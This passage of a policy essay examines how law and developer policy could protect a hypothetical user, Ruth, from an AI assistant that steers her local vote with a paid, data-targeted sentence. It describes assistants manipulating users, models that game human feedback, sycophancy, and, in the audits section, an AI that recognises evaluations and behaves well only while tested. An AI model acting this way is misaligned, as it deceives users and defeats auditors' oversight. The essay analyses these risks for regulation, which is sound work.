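In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, it covers neural data and other data that can be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements, skin conductance and variations in heart rate. These other data raise ethical and human rights issues similar to those raised by neural data, according to the guide.

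Several provisions of UNESCO's framework on neurotechnology fit Ruth's case. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the framework asks states to prohibit using neural data manipulatively in recommender systems, to restrict its use for "nudging", and to ban marketing through neurotechnology while people are asleep. A government that followed this advice could stop the company from using data from her sleep headband to choose which article about the street to show her.

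The Recommendation is not legally binding. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that it contains no enforceable prohibitions, and doubts that its emphasis on informed consent will be enough where systems make probabilistic guesses about mental states. When Ruth taps "agree", she can understand that the headband records her sleep, but she can't know what a program will be able to infer from the recordings in two years, and the company may not know either.

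### Five American laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so most of the legislation has come from the states. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counts five state laws on neural data and a bill in Delaware that had passed the legislature but was awaiting the governor's signature. Four of the five laws extend existing privacy laws.

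| State | Nervous system data covered | What the company must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Central and peripheral | Get consent first | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California (2024) | Central and peripheral, unless inferred from non-neural information | Limit its use if the customer asks | Attorney general and state privacy agency |
| Montana (2025) | Central and peripheral | Get consent first | Attorney general |
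| Connecticut (2025) | Central only | Get consent first | Attorney general |
| Vermont (2026) | Neural data in general | Nothing specific | Nobody |

Colorado's and California's laws cover data from both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves running to the rest of the body), while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. A wristband that picks up the signals nerves send to muscles could therefore fall under the first two laws but not Connecticut's. Connecticut's law took effect on July 1, 2026, after passing the state senate 33–2 and the house 127–15 (Collins, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, 2026). Montana's passed by an overwhelming majority and became law without the governor's signature (Cooley, *Montana on the Brain*, 2025). Almost nobody in politics seems to oppose protecting brain data, at least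 while few companies depend on it.

California has the weakest consent rule of the first four states. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes a right there to opt out and to limit a company's use of neural data to what is reasonably necessary for the product. Until Ruth finds and uses the setting, the company can use her data for more than that. In the other three states, the company has to ask first, although she may agree without reading the request.

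Colorado's law has a different weakness, though readers disagree about how serious it is. The law covers neural data as a type of "biological data", and the definition of that category includes a limit to data used for identifying people. Fortune (2024) reported that the law therefore protects brain data only when a company collects it to identify someone, and not when it wants to infer emotions. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, interpret the limit as applying only to biological data that is not neural. On Fortune's reading, the law would give Ruth almost no protection, because the headband company already knows who she is and wants her data to infer her emotions.

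Vermont's law is the most ambitious and the least practical. It recognizes six rights, including mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized manipulation of brain activity. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law does not explain how people can exercise these rights or what companies must do to respect them, and that it has no enforcement mechanism. The bill as introduced would have let people sue companies and required companies to delete neural data after a customer withdrew consent, according to a survey of state bills by Cooley (2026).

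The other four laws don't let individuals sue either, so Ruth would have to persuade a state official to take up her case. Some of the bills that Cooley surveyed would let people sue. One of these, in Illinois, would also presume at least $10,000 in damage whenever a company unlawfully passed on a person's neural data.

The proposed federal MIND Act would define neural data and direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to study data that can reveal thoughts, emotions and cognitive states. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in 2026 that the bill had not advanced and probably would not that year. For now the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it has to decide case by case whether a practice is unfair or deceptive.

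That power is most useful when a company breaks a promise, but many companies make few promises. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigned for Chile's amendment, reviewed 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. The policies of 29 appeared to allow access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits, and 60 percent of the 30 told customers nothing specific about how they handled that data.

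Skeptics think legislators are reacting to dangers that do not exist yet. In Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*, the lawyer Kristen Mathews said she knew of no company doing the kind of cognitive manipulation the MIND Act warns about, and that it might be two decades away. She also thinks "neural data" may be too broad to regulate as one category. Her objections are a good reason to expect little from these laws soon, but not necessarily to delay them, since rules are easier to pass before an industry has formed around the data.

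### What the laws would do for Ruth

The headband is easy to classify because its electrodes measure brain activity. Its recordings count as neural data in all of these states, subject to the doubt about Colorado.

Ruth's heart rate is harder to classify, because nerves help control the heart but her watch measures blood flow, which is a later effect. California excludes data inferred from non-neural information, so an estimate of her stress from her pulse would probably fall outside its neural data rule. Montana excludes the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate, and Cooley found the same exclusion in one of the Illinois bills. Connecticut's law doesn't cover the peripheral nervous system. Other rules on health data may still apply to the watch, depending on what the company uses it for.

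A company's promise not to sell such data may protect Ruth less than she expects. Magee and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, headsets and fitness wearables. Meta, Microsoft and the fitness company WHOOP said they did not sell personal data but reserved the right to use it to target advertising. The campaign in Ruth's town might therefore be able to pay the company to target ads using her pulse data, without buying the data itself.

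Ruth's chats are not neural data in any of the first four states, but they are still personal information. California's general privacy law also counts a profile of someone's attitudes as personal information, so Ruth could ask to see or delete hers. The state gives extra protection to the contents of people's messages, unless the business holding them was the intended recipient. Ruth sent her messages to the assistant, so they don't get this protection.

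As a result, these laws most strongly protect the data from which the company can currently learn the least about her vote. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) notes that some newer proposals expressly include information derived from non-neural sources, such as behavior, while others exclude it.

### Regulating the inference instead

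Magee, Ienca and Farahany think lawmakers were wrong to borrow a scientific category for a legal purpose. Colorado's legislature justified its law on the grounds that neural data can reveal mental states and emotions, but eye movements can reveal them too. They propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", which would include neural data and any other data from biometric sensors that could be used to infer mental states. Companies would need explicit consent and could collect only what they needed for a stated purpose. Where possible, devices would process the raw signals themselves. Ruth's watch, for example, could work out whether she was asleep and send only that answer to the company.

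One objection to this definition is that almost any data can reveal something about a mind. Step counts may be a sign of depression, and typing speed a sign of fatigue. Because the definition depends on what someone *could* infer, it would also cover more data as AI improved, without any legislature voting on the change. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on identification already face similar uncertainty, and that regulators could issue guidance on doubtful cases.

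Limiting the definition to sensors keeps it from covering everything, but it fits Ruth's case poorly because it would cover her pulse and leave out most of what she types. Scholars have proposed a broader category, "mental data", meaning any data that can be processed to infer mental states. That would include her chats, her grocery orders and the parking tickets that gave her away to the analyst. If all of these needed special consent, she would get so many requests that she would probably agree to them all.

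In his essay, Muñoz proposes governing data by its use rather than its source. Under such a rule, the supermarket could use Ruth's orders to deliver her groceries but not to estimate her mood for a political campaign. A company would have special duties when it inferred her state of mind, whatever data it started with.

A language model makes such a rule harder to apply, because the company may never record an inference. It can give the model a year of chats and ask for a sentence that will persuade Ruth. The model may produce the line about the drop-off bays without writing down that she is anxious about her mother, and an inspector would find only the chats and the reply. A workable rule would therefore have to cover the company's purpose in using the chats, as well as any psychological profile it kept. It would also have to allow welcome inferences, such as when the assistant infers that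 Ruth is upset and answers more gently.

The Government of Spain observes that the debate in Europe has been less about new rights than about adapting existing law, although in 2025 the Spanish region of Cantabria introduced a bill to protect neural data explicitly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives special protection to data revealing certain subjects, including health and political opinions, whatever the source. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that reveals such things only indirectly. Critics of the ruling complained that nearly all data would become sensitive, a complaint also made about the concept of cognitive biometrics.

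The GDPR limits the problem by giving special protection to data about listed subjects, rather than to every mental state. Ruth's opinion of the street plan is probably a political opinion, so the company would need a special legal basis, such as her explicit consent, to infer it from her chats. But Magee and colleagues point out that data about emotions or consumer preferences may not be sensitive under the GDPR if it is unrelated to a listed subject. The company might therefore need Ruth's explicit consent to predict her vote, but not to infer that she was tired and easier to persuade.

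## Rules and designs against manipulation

Limits on what the company may infer about Ruth don't restrict how it uses what it may lawfully know. Other safeguards apply later, when a campaign pays to change her mind, software picks the message, or the assistant delivers it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Suppose Ruth's town is in the European Union, where Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a short list of AI practices. The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

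The first ban concerns manipulation. Apart from the obvious requirement that somebody sells or uses an AI system, it has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
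3. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* count both images that flash by too fast to notice and misdirection as subliminal techniques. Misdirection means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. An assistant that talks up the drop-off bays to keep Ruth from asking about their opening hours might qualify.

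Manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a situation, such as exhaustion, that makes someone easier to influence. The ban covers both hidden techniques and those that people notice but cannot resist, and it applies even if no human intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' models did when they encouraged susceptible users. A provider can escape liability if it had taken proper precautions and the manipulation was merely incidental.

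Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may not count if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but this exception applies only if the provider did not intend the system for sensitive contexts and nobody deployed it in one. The Commission lists elections as an example of a sensitive context, so the provider of an assistant that made 11 false claims about a local vote could not rely on the exception with much confidence.

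The second condition, that the distortion go beyond lawful persuasion, is harder to establish because a measured effect doesn't prove it. If the company's own tests showed that a message raised the yes vote by 4 points, a regulator would know that it had changed some decisions, but a good argument can do that too. The regulator would also have to examine how the message worked. It would not have to prove that Ruth herself had changed her mind, since a likely effect is enough. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but the Commission lets them consider a specific person where the manipulation is highly personalized.

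Most attempts to change Ruth's vote would not meet the third condition. The Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and switching from no to yes on a street plan is none of these. It considers the number of people affected and says wider social harm can compound the other kinds, but it insists that the effects on individuals always be material and significant. That makes it hard to meet the condition by arguing that secretly moving thousands of voters harms the town as a whole. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches a similar conclusion about political targeting, which could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

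| What the assistant does | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the bays because the campaign paid | Arguable | Doubtful, since Ruth can weigh the point | No |
| Saves the argument for a night when she is exhausted | Probably | Possibly | No |
| Hides that the bays close on weekday mornings | Yes | Yes, if this decides her vote | Probably not |
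| Uses her exhaustion to sell her a loan she can't repay | Probably | Probably | Yes |

The ban was made for cases like the loan and companion chatbots that encourage self-harm. On the view that undermining someone's judgment is bad enough by itself, freedom of thought can be violated without this kind of serious harm. The AI Act therefore covers manipulation that causes such harm much better than it covers manipulation of opinion.

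A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires distortion and significant harm. Ruth's worry about her mother is not one of these vulnerabilities, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that exploiting other vulnerabilities can still fall under the first ban.

Another ban, which has no harm requirement, forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. If Ruth's employer used her watch data to check whether she was angry at her manager, the employer would be breaking the law even if nothing came of it. But the ban does not protect her at home, and it covers only inferences from biometric data, not from what she types. The Act's preamble also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that waits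 until Ruth is tired may not count as inferring an emotion.

Outside work and school, emotion recognition counts as high-risk AI, so its providers must assess and manage risks. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The amendment also strengthened Article 5. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* lists two additional bans from December 2, 2026, for a total of ten. The new bans concern sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, so they don't change Ruth's position.

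National regulators enforce Article 5, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. But Ruth cannot complain about a payment she doesn't know about. Regulators also can't learn much from the Commission's examples about how to prove a violation, since the Commission wrote them before anyone had a chance to bring a case.

### Political advertising and digital fairness

The EU law that best fits the clinic sentence is the Political Advertising Regulation, which has little to do with AI. Most of it has applied since October 2025. It covers paid messages meant to influence a vote, including a local one. Each message must carry a label that names its sponsor. Online, a company may target a message only with data it collected from the recipient, and only if she explicitly consented to political advertising in particular. The regulation bans profiling that uses sensitive data, such as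 health or political opinions, even with consent. The campaign paid for a sentence about the street vote, and the software chose it because of a clinic. The company appears to have broken all of these rules.

The regulation's requirements also don't depend on whether the sentence was manipulative or harmed Ruth. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance* (2025) calls transparency vital if citizens are to recognize political messages and understand where they come from. But Google and Meta both stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters. The rules work best when investigators can find a payment, so they are of little use against sycophancy or a slant that an assistant picked up in training.

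The Digital Services Act (DSA) has restricted targeting for longer. Online platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to people they know to be minors, or show anyone advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data. They also may not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. However, the DSA defines an online platform roughly as a service that publishes what its users post, such as a social network, so the definition generally excludes private conversations with an assistant.

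A proposed law would close much of this gap. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal uses the DSA's wording on manipulative interfaces but extends the ban to every trader with an online interface, and Article 12 does the same for the DSA's limits on profiling. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the law would not apply until a year after it entered into force.

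Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, the proposed ban does not require significant harm. It is weak in Ruth's case because consumer law protects people as customers, and her vote is not a purchase. However, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that under the proposal, continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. Ruth might well have stopped using the assistant if she had known that its answers were for sale, so hiding the payment affected a decision that consumer law does protect. This argument might work, though it would protect her political opinions only indirectly.

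The Commission's impact assessment had favored a ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, which would have suited her better, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal leaves this out. The proposal does revise the test for who counts as vulnerable, to include people in "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, and not just age or disability, can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the digital rights group EDRi, is less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she points out that companies can detect exhaustion or loneliness and adapt to it. It is hard to say whether one bad night would be grave enough to meet the test, though having a mother in the hospital for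 six weeks might be.

### Chatbots that act like friends

Article 17 of the proposal mostly requires companies to let users turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off unless people opt in.

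Patrick Grady of the think tank ITIF (2026) objects to treating "addictive" design as a category at all. He argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that a definition based on "excessive" use could also apply to books and television. His objection to the word "addictive" is reasonable, but a company that uses nightly contact with a user to choose when to influence them benefits from that contact whether or not a doctor would call it addiction.

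Several governments have written rules specifically for companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required these chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a similar notice if a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human, and requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Both states also require a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. Unlike California's neural data law, its chatbot law lets people sue if a violation injures them.

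These notices correct one false belief, that there is a person on the other end, and Ruth never held it. The notices are also unlikely to weaken persuasion, since disclosing the AI's role made no detectable difference in Matz and colleagues' advertisements.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on humanlike AI that it published in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid providers from aiming to replace users' social lives or to control users psychologically. It would also ban using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Providers would need users' consent to share their conversations with others.

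On paper, this protects Ruth better than Article 5 does, since nobody would have to show significant harm. But someone must decide which decisions are unreasonable, and the draft also bans content that endangers national security or spreads rumors. American free-speech advocates fear this kind of power, which would let an official punish an assistant for leading people to unreasonable conclusions.

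### What developers promise

Like governments, Google DeepMind sets thresholds. Its safety framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe damage unless the company adds safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a new, exploratory level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The method for testing this comes from the company's nine experiments on manipulative tactics. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments, and it plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

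That is more than most developers do, but it is a safeguard against *misuse*, which suggests an outsider abusing the model. In Ruth's case, the company that runs the assistant is itself selling influence. King distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The clinic sentence states a fact, but the fact was selected using a weakness of Ruth's, and no one has checked whether a yes vote is in her interest.

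OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 framework had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk because of its persuasion score. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit a framework for severe harms, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

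OpenAI was probably right by its own definition, since even an AI that beats elite debaters by several points does not obviously kill thousands of people. But that definition leaves out the harm at issue here, which is many small changes in what people believe. A ban on political campaigning would cover Ruth's case directly, if the company enforced it against a paying client.

Since then, a July 2025 EU code of practice for the largest AI models has partly restored coverage of manipulation. Under the code, developers assess four systemic risks, including the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior across large populations or among important decision-makers. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

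Anthropic has concentrated on the model's own conduct. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's test of whether influence is hidden. OpenAI similarly tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own. Such instructions address manipulation that nobody ordered. Google DeepMind's model used manipulative tactics far more often when the researchers told it to, so these instructions are less dependable when the operator wants manipulation.

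### Advertising and memory

Developers' policies on how they make money may matter more to Ruth than their policies on catastrophic risks. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would be labeled and separate from answers, would not influence them, and would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. It also promised not to sell conversations to advertisers and to let users turn off personalization. The clinic sentence would break the promise that advertising would not influence answers, because the payment changed what the answer said.

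The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that people reveal more in open-ended conversations than in searches, and that a company paid by advertisers has reasons to keep them talking. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to personalize the advertisements and posts people see on its platforms in most countries. It excludes several sensitive subjects, including political views.

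Each of these policies blocks a different step. OpenAI's policy lets the company learn about Ruth from her chats and show her advertisements, but keeps sponsors separate from the answers. Anthropic's policy excludes sponsors. Meta keeps sponsors out of the conversation but uses what it learns there in other places where sponsors pay. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study drew a line similar to OpenAI's, between the chatbot's maker and advertisers.

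A company can rewrite a policy whenever it likes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company follows the current one. Consumer protection agencies can punish companies for breaking their promises, but the risk of punishment gives companies an incentive to promise less.

### A duty of loyalty

Ruth's doctor also knows about her worries and could profit from them. The law deals with this by making doctors and lawyers fiduciaries, who must act in the interest of the people who depend on them. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". Their users, like patients, have to hand over sensitive information, cannot check what happens to it, and have little choice but to trust the companies. The companies would therefore owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

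Balkin had the First Amendment in mind. Governments regulate what a lawyer may do with a client's secrets, and this isn't generally considered censorship, because the rule protects a relationship and doesn't favor one side in public debate. A duty of loyalty might therefore survive a First Amendment challenge, as Vermont's law did not. Judges would also have less need to define manipulation, because they would ask whether the company used what Ruth told it in confidence against her interests or for someone else's benefit without her agreement.

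On a strict version of the duty, the clinic sentence is clearly disloyal. A lawyer who took money from the other side to slip a point into her advice would be disloyal even if the point was true and useful. The campaign could still advertise to Ruth, and her assistant could still tell her about the drop-off bays, but the assistant could not take money to do so without her informed consent. Saving arguments for nights when she is exhausted would also be disloyal.

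Balkin's own version is looser. He accepts that online companies make money from their users' data and would not hold them to every duty a doctor owes a patient. He would mainly stop them from acting like con artists, who win trust and then abuse it.

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen published a long critique of the idea that online companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. They argued that corporate directors in the United States already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests constantly conflict with those of users when a company depends on targeted advertising. They compared such a company to a doctor who earns nearly all her income by helping marketers reach her patients, and so could hardly put the patients first. Khan and Pozen predicted that the duty would either be too vague to change anything or require the companies to give up their business. They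 also worried that it would make dominant companies look like trusted professionals and distract legislators from breaking them up or banning the worst practices.

Balkin answered that directors must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This deals with the formal conflict, but in practice a company under constant pressure to sell access will look for the narrowest reading of its duty.

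The objection is weaker for assistants than for the social networks that Khan and Pozen mainly discussed. Ruth asks the assistant for advice and gives it instructions, much as she would a lawyer, and some companies fund their assistants through subscriptions. A duty of loyalty would mostly forbid those companies from doing things they say they don't do. If a company sells access to its assistant's users, the duty would have to forbid the sale, and a plain ban on answers paid for by third parties would be simpler and easier to enforce.

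A duty of loyalty would not help much where nobody is disloyal. A sycophantic assistant that confirms Ruth's opinions because she likes being agreed with may be serving her too eagerly. Loyalty to Ruth also doesn't protect her neighbors if she asks the assistant to help persuade them.

### Telling people

Most of these laws and promises rely on disclosure, but the experiments give little reason to think it protects people against persuasion. Most of the bookshop chatbot's effect remained even with labels. People who knew that a chatbot was sensing their pulse and pupils rated it as less persuasive, but there was no sign that their opinions changed less, so they may have felt more guarded than they were.

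This makes sense, because Ruth still knows about the drop-off bays after she learns that the campaign paid for the sentence about them. The label gives her a reason to be suspicious, but she would have to find out for herself what the assistant left out.

Labels may do more good by informing people other than the message's target. If the assistant published every paid political message with its sponsor and target group, the shopkeepers could read and answer it, and a local reporter could check when the bays are open. The EU's Political Advertising Regulation provides for a public archive of online political advertisements. Such an archive doesn't make Ruth harder to persuade, but the campaign loses the advantage of making arguments its opponents can't see.

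### Letting people edit what the assistant knows

The major assistants let users read and delete stored "memories" and switch memory off. Monteiro and colleagues explain why this gives users less control than it seems to. A memory is a fact taken from what a user wrote, while an inference is a further conclusion the user never stated. In their example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave, and the model can infer something about her health, her job and how she gets along with her manager. Deleting the memory "asked for sick leave" may leave all these inferences in place, and the company can draw them again if it keeps the email.

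Deleting the original messages may not be enough either, because Zaman and Garimella's language model could often infer people's gender without the messages that stated it. Ruth could delete every mention of the clinic, but the log would still contain her questions about hip operations and parking.

For their study, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that could support better controls. It extracts observations from a person's chats and draws inferences from them, giving each inference a confidence level and a link to the messages behind it. Ruth could open "may be anxious about her mother's treatment", see the five messages that led to it, and correct it or limit who could use it. Some participants wanted uncomfortable inferences fixed or removed if they were wrong, while others didn't mind accurate ones as long as they weren't shared further.

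Controls like these cover only the inferences that the company writes down, and Ruth has to set them herself. A default applies to everyone without their having to act, which is why companies care so much whether people have to opt in or opt out.

Turning memory off altogether would probably do little to protect Ruth from persuasion, because advance information added little in the Levers study. The case for turning it off is stronger for sycophancy, since memory profiles made some models much less critical of their users. Ruth might do well to turn memory off before asking whether her opinion is right, but leave it on when asking for recipes.

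### Keeping the data at home

Processing raw data on the device goes a step further, since the company never receives it. Magee and colleagues recommend this for sensor signals, and Ruth's phone could also run the whole assistant, so that her chats stay on the phone. This would protect her against leaks, subpoenas and sales of her log.

Processing Ruth's data on her own phone would keep her opinions private, but it would not necessarily protect her against steering. The campaign could send the same ten messages to every phone in town, along with a small program that picks the one most likely to persuade the phone's owner. The company would never learn that Ruth's mother had an operation, yet Ruth would still read the same sentence about the clinic. To prevent this, she would also need to control what the software on her phone is designed to achieve.

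### Audits

An outside auditor could look for steering without waiting for a complaint. The auditor would create artificial users with identical logs, except that half the logs would mention a mother at the clinic. Each user would ask the assistant about parking, and the auditor would count how often the assistant mentioned the drop-off bays and the shopkeepers' objections in each group. Repeating the test before and after a campaign signed a contract could show whether the contract had changed the answers.

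Such a test costs much less than an experiment on persuasion, because the auditor measures what the assistant writes and doesn't have to find out whether anyone believed it. Suppose the assistant mentions the bays in 20 percent of its answers to ordinary users and 30 percent of its answers to users with a mother at the clinic. About 290 artificial users in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need thousands of volunteers per group to detect a one-point change in human opinion.

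The auditor would still have to interpret the result, since a difference of 10 points might come from manipulation or from the assistant helping people who visit the clinic. The before-and-after comparison helps with this, but only if the auditor knows about the contract, which requires access to the company's books as well as its product. George and colleagues' method for spotting users whom an adversary has influenced also depends on records that usually only the company has.

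A system might also behave well only while it is being tested. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include an AI that learns to recognize an evaluation and suspends its bad behavior until the test is over. Artificial users are easier to recognize than real ones, because few real people have tidy logs that go back only a few days. A test using real conversations donated by volunteers would be harder for the system to recognize, but volunteers are harder to recruit, and no two of them differ in only one respect.

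### Slower and shorter

Of the measures covered here, limiting how much an assistant may write has the best experimental support, though only in a narrow sense. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. It was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so such a limit would reduce the effect but not come close to removing it.

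It would also make the assistant worse at nearly everything else. For example, a user who wanted a letter to a landlord would get it in 54-word installments, a minute and a half apart. A narrower rule could apply only when the assistant argues about a vote, but then the company or an official would have to decide which conversations those are, including whether a question about parking, like Ruth's, counts.

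The clinic sentence is already short. A limit on length would force the campaign to choose its few words carefully, which is when knowing something about the reader is most likely to help. So a length limit, the rule with the best evidence against a flood of claims, might make personal data a little more valuable.
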